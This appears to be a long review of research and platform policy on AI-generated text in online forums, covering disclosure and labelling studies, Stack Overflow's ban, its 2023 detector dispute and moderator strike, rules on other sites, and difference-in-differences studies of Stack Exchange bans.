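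AI doesn't always lower the quality of a discussion. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with simulated discussions in which AI-generated summaries improved the quality of people's comments but reduced engagement. The summaries may have done less harm because a summary is separate from the conversation and doesn't pass for a participant.

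### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

Readers who don't suspect AI often think better of the writer. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about their views on political questions. Each then received an AI version, based on their rating of the issue, their notes or their own paragraph, and could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited 23% of the AI versions and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63% of the time.

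A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI versions scored 23 points higher for informativeness, 10 for clarity and 8 for the writer's confidence. They also made the writers seem better educated, more likely to be native English speakers and more extreme in their politics, though most writers did not want to seem more extreme. Warning another group of writers about such changes did not make them edit more or choose AI less often.

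With AI assistance, writers whose own paragraphs made them seem unsure gained 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 3. Among a further 8,798 readers, the same team found that the more the AI had distorted a writer's image, the more readers trusted the writer and were persuaded by the AI writing.

These were opinions about British politics, so the gain may be smaller for answers that readers can test. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), an experiment on unlabelled posts, found that readers trusted AI-altered posts no less than the originals. More detailed prompts made the AI versions seem more trustworthy but also made them easier to recognise.

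### What a label does

Readers often rate the same text lower once they learn that AI wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Parshakov and colleagues in which participants preferred AI answers when the source was hidden, but the preference dropped once they knew the source. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which readers rated news articles higher when told that a person, rather than a computer, had written them. In a blind test, however, the computer-written articles had scored higher on credibility.

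The penalty varies with what researchers measure. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), labels made a text seem less accurate to readers but had little effect on their interest in it or their support for the policy it presented. Gallegos and colleagues, whom Møller and colleagues cite, found that AI labels did not make messages less persuasive. Labels seem to affect people's opinion of a text more than their views on its subject. Labelling AI arguments on r/changemyview might therefore have made readers more wary without making the arguments much less persuasive.

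Sharing is the least studied outcome. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, Li and Yang (2024) showed people accurate and inaccurate information with or without an AI label, and measured perceived accuracy, credibility and willingness to share. According to the LinkedIn study, they found that the label had no significant effect, whether AI or a person had written the text. But *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, which describes several studies by researchers at Copenhagen Business School, found that identical posts attracted less engagement when labelled as AI-generated. The drop was substantial for posts labelled fully AI-generated, smaller for those labelled AI-enhanced, and largest for emotional posts. Both findings may be right, since Li and Yang tested information, and a label may reduce engagement with personal stories more than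 with facts.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which detailed statements about how a newsroom had used AI lowered news readers' trust, but not every disclosure did. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version. The drop in trust suggests that posters who follow Stack Exchange's rule to name the tool and mark the AI passages could lose more trust than they would with a short notice.

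### The penalty for honesty and the penalty for being caught

The most extensive work on disclosure is Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma*, a set of 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, mainly because the work then seemed less legitimate. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Softer wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent it either, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

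Being exposed by someone else reduced trust more than disclosing AI use did. Schilke told the university that exposure was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned." In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, Reimann and Schilke conclude that being upfront may be the better policy in the end.

Whether a poster does better to disclose AI use or stay silent depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose disclosure lowers trust by *d*, exposure lowers it by *c*, and the chance of exposure is *p*. A poster who cares only about trust does better by staying silent whenever *p* × *c* is less than *d*. If exposure lowers trust three times as much as disclosure, silence is better when the chance of being caught is below one in three.

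On many forums, posters are probably better off not disclosing that they used AI. Most readers are poor at recognising AI text, and nobody on r/changemyview reported noticing it in four months. Being exposed also does less harm on a site where people use pseudonyms, since they can open another account, though an established answerer on Stack Overflow would have years of reputation to lose. Sites that ban AI text remove posts that disclose it, so posters there can keep their posts up only by not disclosing.

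*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) lists how often others disclose among the factors that affect a writer's choice, alongside the risk of detection and the penalties for a false claim. When few people disclose, an honest label makes a post look worse than unlabelled posts that may have had the same help, which adds to the pressure not to disclose. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) cites research in which writers feared that disclosure would make their work seem less original and less credible.

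A site can give people more reason to disclose AI use by making exposure more likely, by making its consequences more serious, or by making the consequences of disclosure milder. The first two depend on detection, and they also increase the potential harm to people whom a detector or moderator wrongly accuses.

### When suspicion falls on human writers

Undisclosed AI posts can also harm people who never use AI, if readers respond by trusting everyone less. Early evidence comes from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019), in which people reported how much they trusted Airbnb hosts based on their profiles. When participants believed that AI had written all the profiles, they trusted the hosts about as much as when they believed that people had written them all. When they believed that AI had written some and people had written others, they distrusted the hosts whose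 profiles carried an AI label or seemed AI-written to them. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

According to the LinkedIn study, people had written all of the profiles. The loss of trust therefore came entirely from what participants believed, and it affected human writers. Any forum where some posts are AI-generated and few are labeled resembles the mixed set.

Later studies have found the same loss of trust in other settings. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites examples from chats, online dating and email. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), the email study found that readers trusted a message less the more AI involvement they believed it had. That paper itself found, as its title indicates, that AI made no difference to how people saw text messages. In experiments with suggested replies in live chats, *Artificial intelligence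 in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2021) found that people took a negative view of AI in conversation, but that using it improved their opinions of each other.

These studies mostly show that suspicion harms the person suspected. They offer less evidence that the harm spreads to human posts that nobody suspects. The 14% figure from Møller and colleagues' control groups is a rough measure of mistaken suspicion, not of lost trust. Those participants had no AI tool and the rules forbade outside ones, though a few participants may have broken the rules.

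Labels might even have the opposite effect on unlabelled posts. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* warns that readers may assume any unlabelled text was written by a human and trust it more, even if it is wrong. Partial labelling would then help people who hide their AI use. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how reliable readers think the labels are. A missing label is good evidence of a human author if the forum labels most of its AI text, but it means little if the forum labels only what posters declare, and readers may not realise this.

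### Time, membership and norms

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions. Participants in Møller and colleagues' experiment talked for thirty minutes in total, so it can't show whether people would have tired of the tools, learned to use them better or given up on the discussions. People who use chatbots heavily recognise AI text much better than others do, so a penalty measured in one session could grow over months as readers learn to spot AI. It could also shrink as AI use becomes ordinary.

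The participants were also strangers. Members of a long-standing forum know which regulars are reliable, and a reader who has followed a regular for ten years may not care that one answer sounds like ChatGPT. But the same reader may feel more betrayed if they learn that the regular has been pasting ChatGPT's answers for months. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked, "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" Answering her question would require following r/changemyview's members before and after April 2025, and neither the draft nor Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis of the comments does that.

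Community norms probably have the most influence on how much trust AI use loses. If AI use reduces trust because it seems illegitimate, as Schilke and Reimann argue, it should reduce trust more where a community has agreed that members write their own words. The r/changemyview moderators call their subreddit "a decidedly human space", while LinkedIn once put an AI writing tool in its post editor. Paid participants in a general sample don't share either community's norms, so the average loss of trust among them could be too low an estimate for r/changemyview and too high for LinkedIn.

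Testing undisclosed AI text in a real community means deceiving its members, and Zurich's ethics committee now intends to coordinate with communities before such studies begin. But a community that knows about an experiment will look for AI, which changes the result. Using downloaded threads, as OpenAI did, avoids the deception, but the people in those threads can't reply. Experiments on labels or disclosure rules don't require deception, because a site can vary them openly. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

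## Platform rules, enforcement and what moderators report

Stack Overflow's moderators announced a ban on AI-generated text within a week of ChatGPT's release and still enforce it. In 2023 they went on strike over the company's limits on enforcement. Other forums instead allow exceptions, require labels or check accounts, so their moderators have to establish different things before removing a post.

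### Why Stack Overflow banned AI text

The moderators who happened to be on Stack Overflow during the weekend after ChatGPT came out imposed the ban. They announced it on Monday 5 December 2022 and called it temporary because they did not think a few moderators had the right to impose a permanent rule, according to Stack Overflow's *Policy*. They wanted to keep the site working while users discussed the matter and the company decided what to do across the Stack Exchange network. The company left the choice to each site. Votes on Stack Overflow were overwhelmingly in favour of the ban, and the moderators dropped the word "temporary".

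The moderators' argument was mostly about workload, because wrong answers could be posted quickly but took a long time to expose. With thousands arriving, they decided they had to act quickly, which meant "dealing with users, rather than individual posts". They may therefore sanction a user for posting AI text "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable."

The ban covers everything on the site except users' own profiles. The version of 29 July 2026 also bans asking a chatbot to reword an answer the user wrote. That is stricter than the view of the r/AskHistorians moderator who accepted a historian's ChatGPT translation.

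Stack Overflow's Help Center page *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* sets out the penalties for posting AI-generated text. Moderators will probably delete the post, and its author loses any reputation it earned. Moderators may also warn the author, and may suspend repeat offenders. The page explains the ban partly by what askers expect, which is an answer that a person wrote and checked. They could have asked a chatbot themselves, and may already have done so. The page also explains that chatbots can't cite their sources to the network's standard, so naming the chatbot as the author doesn't tell readers where the information came from.

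Some of these reasons have held up better than others. The July 2026 text still describes the rate of correct answers as too low, which was plainly true of GPT-3.5 but is much less true of current models on self-contained questions. Better models weaken the workload argument less. If a model is right nine times out of ten, somebody still has to read all ten answers to find the wrong one, which may be harder to spot than it was in 2022. The argument that askers could have consulted a chatbot themselves gets stronger as chatbots improve.

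### The dispute over detectors

For the first six months, moderators on Stack Overflow could go straight to a 30-day suspension for AI text. On 29 May 2023 the company privately ordered moderators across the network to stop using detectors as evidence and to stop suspending people for posting AI text at all. It published the order on Meta Stack Exchange two months later. The only acceptable proof was the author's own voluntary admission about that particular post, and moderators could not ask for one or trick somebody into it. Obvious chatbot leftovers, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, counted as an admission.

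The company had run detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors wrongly flagged 32% of the posts, give or take 6 percentage points. Flagging a post when either of two detectors did so raised the false positive rate to about 50%, and requiring both to agree lowered it to about 12%. Two detectors that each wrongly flagged 32% of human posts independently would produce similar rates of 1 − 0.68² = 54% and 0.32² = 10%, respectively.

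The company then misinterpreted the 50% as the share of positive verdicts that could be wrong, but it had measured the share of human posts that got a positive verdict. The share of positive verdicts that are wrong also depends on how many of the posts that moderators checked were AI text.

Suppose moderators ran 100 suspicious posts through a detector that wrongly flagged 32% of human posts and caught 90% of AI ones. If 80 of the posts were AI text, it would flag 72 of those and about 6 human posts, so 8% of its flags would be wrong. If only 20 were AI text, it would flag 18 of those and about 26 human posts, so 59% of its flags would be wrong. The company's survey could not show which case was closer to the truth, because that depended on how often the moderators' initial suspicions were correct.

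The company also examined which users were suspended. It cited research in which detectors misclassified 45% to 80% of non-native English speakers' writing, and it looked for signs of the same bias in its own records. It had no data on users' first languages, so it compared countries. Users in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI text as their share of activity would predict, users in Bangladesh 2.7 times and users in India 1.75 times. The figure for the United States was 0.6. The company blamed the tools, not the moderators, but many moderators still read the order as an accusation of racism.

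Several users objected that people in some countries may have used ChatGPT more, in which case a higher suspension rate would be accurate. Makyen, a moderator who was one of the strikers' negotiators, agreed that real bias would be serious and worth investigating, but noted that only the company could connect users with their locations in bulk. The company could have separated the two explanations by comparing the detectors' error rates by country on posts from before ChatGPT, when differences in ChatGPT use could not have affected the result, but the order includes no such comparison.

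The company also told moderators to disregard intuition, arguing that people had learned what AI text "sounds like" from unreliable detectors. Moderators could still suspend someone for posting a flood of poor answers, but only if the reason was quality. This did not work because judging quality was slow, which was why the ban existed.

The company and the moderators were each partly right. Detectors in 2023 were too inaccurate to justify suspending anyone on a detector score alone, and people writing in a second language were most at risk. But this does not prove that the moderators were wrong about most of the people they suspended, since a score may have been one piece of evidence among several. The company said it did not doubt that people were posting AI answers. In a follow-up post, *GPT on the platform*, Philippe, the company's vice-president of community, reported that the company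 had given moderators the data behind its figures. The post also discussed data on why Stack Overflow was shrinking, so the company was also thinking about lost users.

### The strike of 2023

On 5 June, a week after the order, moderators and other users stopped work. They argued that the company had in effect forbidden them to remove AI answers and had overridden decisions made by communities. On the Unix & Linux site, for example, users had agreed that AI answers were unwelcome. The strikers also complained that the company's private instructions differed from the version it had announced publicly, and that they were not allowed to reveal the difference.

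By 9 June the strikers' open letter had more than 1,100 signatures, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). Over 100 came from the network's 538 "diamond" moderators, who have the most authority on their sites. A group of volunteers turned off Smoke Detector, the software they use to find spam, and the moderator Mithical told IT Brew that spam often stayed up for half an hour or more. On the Mathematics site, elected moderators did almost no work for four weeks, and more than 500 user reports piled up.

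Three representatives from each side negotiated on a private Discord server and announced an agreement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove text if it showed one strong sign that AI had written it, or several weak ones. A strong sign is one that practically never appears in human writing. Penalties would start with a warning and escalate. A working group of staff, moderators and experienced users would propose new signs and test their accuracy before anyone relied on them.

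In the interim policy on Meta Stack Exchange, Philippe called the May order "obviously flawed in a number of ways" and apologised to moderators who had felt accused of racism. The list of signs is secret at the moderators' request. Moderators don't have to file their evidence each time they remove a post, but must be able to produce it if staff ask.

Keeping the signs secret makes them harder to evade, since anyone who knew them could edit them out. The company also hides how it detects people who use other accounts to vote for their own posts. But suspended users can't see the case against them, and one commenter called the result a secret and empty policy for everyone except moderators. These users depend on staff to check the decision. The negotiations had revealed that staff normally upheld moderators' decisions without asking for their reasons, while moderators had been sending unhappy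 users to staff, believing that someone would investigate. The company changed its guidance so that staff now ask moderators for their reasons when a case is unclear.

The company also agreed to test how well moderators could recognise AI text, using methods rigorous enough for publication. Neither side had such a measurement when the dispute began. One user commenting on the interim policy had seen no compelling evidence that moderators wrongly suspended people for AI text more often than for other offences. The company had no direct evidence that they did, only error rates for detection software.

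*Reshaping platform governmentality*, an academic study of the strike, focuses more on power than on AI. It describes how moderators used the platform's features against its owner, mobilised other users and negotiated for more autonomy. The agreement fits that description because much of it concerns how the company makes rules. Moderators now get at least seven business days to comment on binding network-wide policies, and staff can't require action against users unless a public policy supports it.

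Stack Overflow's moderators had also found that many of the people they warned or suspended did not know about the ban, so the company tested a banner reminding people of it. Stack Exchange (2024) reported that the banner had no significant effect on how many answers people posted but reduced the number of posts flagged as AI-generated. All sites in the network can now turn it on. Because flags record only suspected AI use, some of the drop may have come from people disguising their AI text better. Still, if some people broke the rule because they did not know about it, a reminder was an easy remedy that risked no false accusations.

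### Stack Overflow in late 2026

The ban stands, but Stack Overflow now also runs a site for AI-written posts. In June 2026 it opened a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where coding agents (AI programs that write and run code with little supervision) exchange what they have learned. In its announcement, Stack Overflow (2026) argued that developers increasingly direct agents to write code instead of writing it themselves. According to InfoQ (2026), agents are meant to search the site first, post only when they find something undocumented, and return later to report whether a fix worked. Each agent's posts are tied to a person's Stack Overflow account, and that person must approve them before publication.

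Keeping AI posts on a separate site solves the disclosure problem there, because every reader knows what they are reading, but it doesn't stop people from pasting AI answers into the original site. DevClass points out that the company's own experiments with AI answers are awkward, given that its help page tells users there is no sense in posting answers they could get from a chatbot.

In an October 2026 post that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length, the company's senior vice-president of community describes the site's "human-validated content" as material for training and improving AI models. That content is worth less to a model's developer if a model wrote it, so the ban protects something the company sells as well as the site's users.

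### Bans, exceptions and labels elsewhere

Hacker News also bans all AI-generated text in what people write on the site, though the articles they link to may be AI-generated. "We don't allow genai text on HN itself," its moderator dang wrote in July 2026, adding that enforcement is a separate question. Because Hacker News is a place for conversation, the case for its rule doesn't depend on AI comments being wrong and holds even as models improve.

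On MathOverflow, a Q&A site for research mathematicians, moderators will probably delete a post if they think AI generated the mathematics, but someone who used AI only to draft the text should disclose it (*What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*). This protects the mathematics, which readers come for, and leaves room for mathematicians who write poor English. However, moderators must work out which part came from the model, and a detector can't distinguish a human proof from an AI proof when AI wrote the prose of both.

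Under Stack Exchange's 2024 rules, sites in its network that permit AI text must require people to reference it like any other outside source. Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, permits AI text. The *Policy On Artificial Intelligence* of Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system, requires people to mark AI text clearly in forum posts, bug reports, e-mails and wiki edits.

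Under a disclosure rule, moderators still have to find unlabelled AI text in the same way as under a ban. The rule's advantage is that it gives honest users a legitimate way to post AI text.

| Type of rule | Current example | What breaks the rule | What a moderator has to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Stack Overflow, Hacker News | Any AI text in a post | That AI wrote some of it |
| Ban with exceptions | MathOverflow | AI-generated mathematics | That AI produced the mathematics and not only the wording |
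| Required disclosure | Server Fault, Whonix | AI text without a label | That AI wrote it and the author did not say so |
| Proof of personhood | Reddit | An account with no person behind it | That nobody can pass the check |
| Ban on AI projects | r/opensource | Promoting software that uses AI or that AI made | How the software was made |

### Reddit's checks on suspected bots

Reddit has no site-wide rule against writing posts with AI and leaves that to each subreddit. Since 25 March 2026 it has required accounts to show that a person is behind them, but only if it suspects they are bots, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Reddit may suspect an account because of its activity or technical signals, such as how fast it posts. The owner can respond with a passkey, Face ID or World ID, a digital proof that the holder is human, or with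 a government document where the law requires one. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the aim was to confirm that there is "a person behind the account, not who that person is".

Checking that a person is behind an account can catch an automated operation that builds up karma across hundreds of accounts, but not a person who pastes in chatbot answers. The Zurich researchers on r/changemyview could probably have passed too, since people ran their accounts and reviewed each comment. The subreddit's moderators objected to AI arguments and invented life stories, neither of which is evidence that an account has no human owner.

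### The r/opensource ban

In October 2026 r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, banned any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI." Zorz (2026), in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*, lists the other requirements. A project must be at least a year old and actively maintained, with an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The poster needs a Reddit account at least a year old and a substantial history on the site. Anyone who tries to post and then asks the moderators for an exception gets a permanent ban. Registered nonprofits can skip the minimums if they get approval first.

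The moderators argued partly from values, calling AI in its present form "incongruent to this open source community", according to Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English*. They also cited workload, since they expected about 20 requests for exceptions a day. The thresholds also make sense as stand-ins for effort, because an agent can produce a working program and a polished description in an afternoon, but not a year of maintenance or a community of users. Some AI projects will still meet them, because a project begun with AI in 2025 is now old enough.

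These rules also exclude people who have never used AI. One developer told the subreddit that their package no longer qualified because it had a single contributor, although they had maintained it for nine years and it had more than 300 stars (bookmarks from other users) on GitHub. More than a dozen commenters asked whether the rule now covered the Linux kernel, saying that its creator, Linus Torvalds, uses AI to work on it.

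One subreddit's rule tells people who don't speak English to find another community. The moderators said they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" text, and that someone who doesn't know English can't check whether a translation is right. AI translations are outside the scope of at least one leading detector, so it doesn't solve the first problem. The rule therefore excludes everyone who doesn't speak English because moderators can't identify which of them post AI-written text. Another moderator of the subreddit, ssddanbrown, disagreed with the rule, especially its wording, and had learned about the changes only from moderation notifications. A gentler rule might ask people to post the original beside the translation so that bilingual readers could compare them.

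Someone asked how the moderators would distinguish a project that AI had written from one whose developer had used AI to look for bugs. Wolvereness, the moderator who announced the rules, replied that there was no "objective" way. The rules leave removal to the moderators' judgment, so enforcement will depend on who is on duty. The rules also target software more than text, so the moderators may well remove an AI-written project with a hand-written description while keeping a human-made project whose owner had a chatbot write the post.

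In April 2026, r/programming temporarily imposed a broader ban, covering all content about language models, because of repetitive posts and declining discussion, according to Boran (2026) in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*. Banning a subject is easier to enforce than banning AI-generated text, since anyone can see what a post is about, but it also removes good human writing on the subject and permits AI text about everything else.

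### What moderators report

The main study of moderators is still Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman's 2023 Cornell study, based on interviews with fifteen people who together oversaw more than 100 subreddits. The moderators worried about poorer content, damage to relations between members, and rules they could not enforce consistently. Some feared that AI would, in words Boran quotes, "squeeze some of the humanity out" of Reddit. How much each worry mattered to a moderator depended on their forum's purpose.

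Almost everyone who reviews other people's work complains about the time AI-generated submissions take. Programmers describe the burden in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), a study of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts. One team of six reviewers was receiving 30 sets of proposed code changes a day. Other reviewers felt that people submitting AI code were using them as unpaid checkers and passing the mistakes they found back to the AI to fix.

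The signs of AI-generated text range from conclusive to very weak. The strongest are leftover chatbot phrases, such as "As a large-language model" or advice to try asking on a forum like Stack Overflow, which hardly anyone would post except by careless pasting. Programmers told each other to look for emojis in code comments, unusual characters, long-winded style and a comment on every step. Answers that arrive faster than a person could type are also suspicious, but the company's 2023 order allowed moderators to treat timing only as a reason to check the quality of a user's posts. Style is a weaker sign because some people write that way, and it becomes less useful as models change. One Stack Exchange user therefore argued for keeping the list of signs out of the formal policy, because the company can't revise a policy as quickly as new models appear.

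Moderators suspect many posts of being AI-generated but can do little about them because the signs are suggestive, not conclusive. One developer in the Baltes study said, "the comment smells like AI but I just can't prove it". Removing such a post risks punishing an innocent person, while leaving it up can lead other users to conclude that the rule isn't serious. Boran argues that false accusations can destroy a community's trust.

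Interviews are good evidence of this burden and of why moderators object to AI text, but poor evidence of how common the problems are. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed only moderators of subreddits that restrict AI content, so their sample excluded moderators who see no problem. Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "ai slop", which is usually a complaint about AI. They also used an AI tool to sort the posts by topic, though one of them checked every label and changed 234. Boran's column reports a 50% drop in quality and 74% of people seeing a decline in trust, but it gives no source for either figure, and fifteen interviews could not have produced them.

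Moderators' impressions can't show whether a rule works. If they notice fewer AI posts after a ban, people may be posting fewer or hiding them better, or the models may have stopped using the phrases that moderators look for. The text of a rule is even less informative, because it records only what a community, or whoever runs it, considers acceptable. Stack Overflow's written ban was the same in June 2023 as in January, but for two months moderators could hardly enforce it.

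### Ban, disclose or tolerate

The strongest argument for a ban is that moderators can delete an answer once they are sure a chatbot wrote it, without working out whether it is right. A ban also sets a clear expectation, and the response to Stack Overflow's banner suggests that some people will comply if they know about the rule. Its weakness is that moderators often cannot prove who wrote a post. If they require strong proof, they miss most of the people who hide their AI use carefully, but if they accept weak proof, they accuse people who wrote their own posts.

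Requiring disclosure lets a site keep useful AI answers and lets readers decide how much to trust them. This suits sites where readers can test answers, such as Server Fault, where an administrator can try a command on a spare machine. But posters who disclose AI use lose some of the trust that those who hide it usually keep, and r/CryptoCurrency replaced its disclosure rule with a ban.

Some people would tolerate AI text and judge only its quality. In the Python forum debate *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, one member opposed any ban on labelled AI quotations, while others opposed allowing language models at all. Stack Exchange in effect tolerated AI text in May 2023, when it told moderators to act on repeated bad answers and ignore where they came from. Judging only quality avoids accusations that the evidence can't support, and it holds answers by people and machines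 to the same standard. This approach gets easier to defend as models improve, but it works badly on a forum where members come to talk to one another.

Much of the disagreement over banning AI text stems from differences in how quickly posts can be checked. When checking is quick, tolerating AI text does little harm, because votes and comments will expose most bad answers. But when it takes an expert half an hour, a forum that tolerates AI text needs more experts than it has, and a ban is more practical even if it removes some correct answers.

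Many of the programmers in the Baltes study favoured making people responsible for what they submit, whatever tool they used. "It's not AI's code, it's my code," one wrote, and some workplaces have made that a formal rule. Teams also limited the size of submissions, made people review their own work before anyone else did, or had them explain it in person. Q&A sites could similarly limit how many answers a new account may post in a day. Moderators could enforce this without judging whether a chatbot wrote an answer, and it would slow down somebody pasting from a chatbot much more than somebody writing by hand. Accountability alone is harder to transfer, because a colleague who keeps submitting broken code has to answer to a manager and protect a reputation at work, whereas a stranger on Stack Overflow loses some points, and only after an expert has taken the time to find the mistake.

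## Natural experiments: what changed when sites banned AI text

Stack Exchange let each of its communities set its own rule on AI text, and by April 2023 eighteen of the nearly 180 had announced bans. Researchers can compare the two groups and look for changes that happened only where a ban was in force. Three teams have studied the bans from the winter of 2022–23. One found that people asked more questions afterwards, and the other two found that they asked fewer.

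### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose two cooking sites each receive 100 questions a week, and one of them bans AI text. Two months later, the site with the ban receives 90 questions a week and the other receives 80. The site without the ban lost 20 questions a week, perhaps because cooks had started asking chatbots, while the site with the ban lost 10. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at the site without the ban from the change at the site with it: −10 − (−20) = +10. The ban's estimated effect is 10 more questions a week than the site would otherwise have had, even though the site shrank.

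The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban both sites would have changed by the same amount, which nobody can observe. If the first site's users were more loyal and it would have fallen only to 95 without a ban, then the ban reduced its total by 5 questions instead of raising it by 10. Researchers can check whether the two sites moved together before the ban, but that helps less if something else changed at about the same time, and ChatGPT had just come out.

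Because sites differ in size, researchers usually compare proportional changes by taking the natural logarithm of the number of questions. A change of 0.01 in the logarithm is one log point. Small changes in log points are nearly the same as percentages, but larger ones need converting. For example, a rise of 22 log points is a rise of about 25%, because e^0.22 is about 1.25.

### Fifteen communities against eighty-five

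Ma and colleagues used data from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to 8 April 2023. Communities that ban AI text may differ from others to begin with, for instance in how strict their moderators are, so the team first looked for comparable ones. They used eight characteristics from around the time of ChatGPT's release, including a community's age, its questions per day, its number of deleted answers and whether it covered science or technology. From these they estimated how likely each community was to adopt a ban, and compared communities with similar probabilities. This left 15 communities with bans and 85 without. They then fitted an equation to each community's weekly figures:

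outcome = community effect + week effect + β × ban + error

"Ban" is 1 if the community had a ban in force that week and 0 otherwise. The community effect accounts for lasting differences between communities, such as size, and the week effect accounts for anything that affected the whole network, such as Christmas. β is the difference-in-differences estimate.

| Outcome | All communities | Science and technology | Other subjects |
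|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per week | +13 log points | +6 (could be chance) | +22 log points |
| Answers per question | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Questions with an accepted answer within eight hours | −3.3 points, from about 17% | −0.7 (could be chance) | −6.7 points, from about 20% |

The paper reports an overall fall of "3.3%" in the share of questions that got an accepted answer within eight hours, but the figure is in percentage points. The share fell from about 17% to about 13%, a loss of roughly a fifth. The team chose eight hours because the average accepted answer arrives within that time, as do more than 70% of all accepted answers.

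Most of these communities are small. A typical one outside science and technology received about nine questions a week, so a 25% rise meant two or three more. The busiest community in the sample never had more than about 525 questions in a week, so the 15 cannot include Stack Overflow, where people were posting thousands a day.

Extra questions alone don't explain why a smaller share received a quick accepted answer, because the number of such answers also fell. For example, if a community outside science and technology would have had 100 questions without a ban, about 20 of them with an accepted answer within eight hours, it would have about 125 questions with the ban, about 16 of them (13%) with an accepted answer in that time.

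### How far to trust the 13%

Because the communities adopted their bans on different dates, the standard equation partly compares late adopters with communities that had already banned AI text, whose figures may still have been changing in response. This can bias the estimate, so Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna that uses only communities with no ban yet as the comparison.

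The overall effects then became too small to distinguish from chance. Questions rose 7 log points, with a standard error almost as large, and the share with a quick accepted answer fell 2.3 points. Outside science and technology, the effects remained: questions rose 17 log points and the share with a quick accepted answer fell 11 points. But the 95% confidence interval for the rise in questions runs from about 1% to about 39%. Two other methods designed for staggered dates gave results closer to the original ones. The increase in questions outside science and technology is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the 13% average for all communities is less reliable.

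Parallel trends are also hard to check here. The typical community had only about five weeks of data before its ban, all of them after ChatGPT's release and many around the holidays. The two groups did not clearly differ during those weeks. The team also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, and found no effect. Restricting the analysis to communities with at least a month of data before the ban gave similar results. These checks do not rule out that communities willing to ban AI text had regulars who were about to become more active anyway.

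### Why questions rose and answers slowed

Ma and colleagues think the explanation lies in how well ChatGPT could answer a community's questions. To measure this, they sampled up to ten questions from each community, 1,612 in all, and had ChatGPT answer them. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise rated each reply's reliability from 1 to 5, using the accepted answer as a reference, and the average was 3.4. In communities where ChatGPT scored below the median, bans raised the number of questions by 22 log points and hardly changed the share that quickly got an accepted answer. Where it scored above the median, the number of questions barely changed and that share fell by 5 points. The pattern makes sense if people return to a site for answers a chatbot can't give, and if answerers had been using chatbots where the output was good enough to post.

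The team's second explanation, that bans attract people who want to interact with other people, has weaker support. They scored questions by how many words about social life they contained and split the communities at the median. Questions rose by 11 log points in the more social half and by 14 in the less social half. Only the first figure was statistically significant, because the estimates for the less social half were noisier. The paper treats this as a difference between the halves, although its own test found no reliable one.

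After the bans, questions and answers outside science and technology became longer, more subjective and more social in their wording, and more of them came from experienced users. Harder questions take longer to answer, so the loss of chatbots may not explain all of the slowdown. Some of the lost quick answers may also have been wrong, since an asker can accept a chatbot's mistake as readily as a person's.

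### Whether the bans removed AI text

These effects would have little to do with AI text if the bans had not reduced it, so Ma and colleagues ran a detector on all 230,000 answers in their sample. They flagged the 3.6% that it rated at least 90% likely to be AI-generated. The flagged share was about the same in both groups before the bans, then fell sharply in communities with bans and rose slightly in the others.

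The detector dates from early 2023. The team cites *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023), in which researchers built detectors from almost 40,000 questions, each with human and ChatGPT answers. *RAID* (2024), a large test of detectors, included one trained to recognise ChatGPT. When set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, it caught 66% of ChatGPT's texts and 30% of GPT-4's. The low rate for GPT-4 matters little here because GPT-4 came out only a few weeks before the study period ended, but the same tool would be nearly useless for studying a ban today.

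The 3.6% is therefore a rough guide to how much AI text Stack Exchange had. If, for illustration, the detector caught 66% of AI answers and never flagged a human one, the true share was about 5.5%. If it caught the same 66% but wrongly flagged 2% of human answers, the share was about 2.5%, and if it wrongly flagged 3.6%, there may have been almost no AI text.

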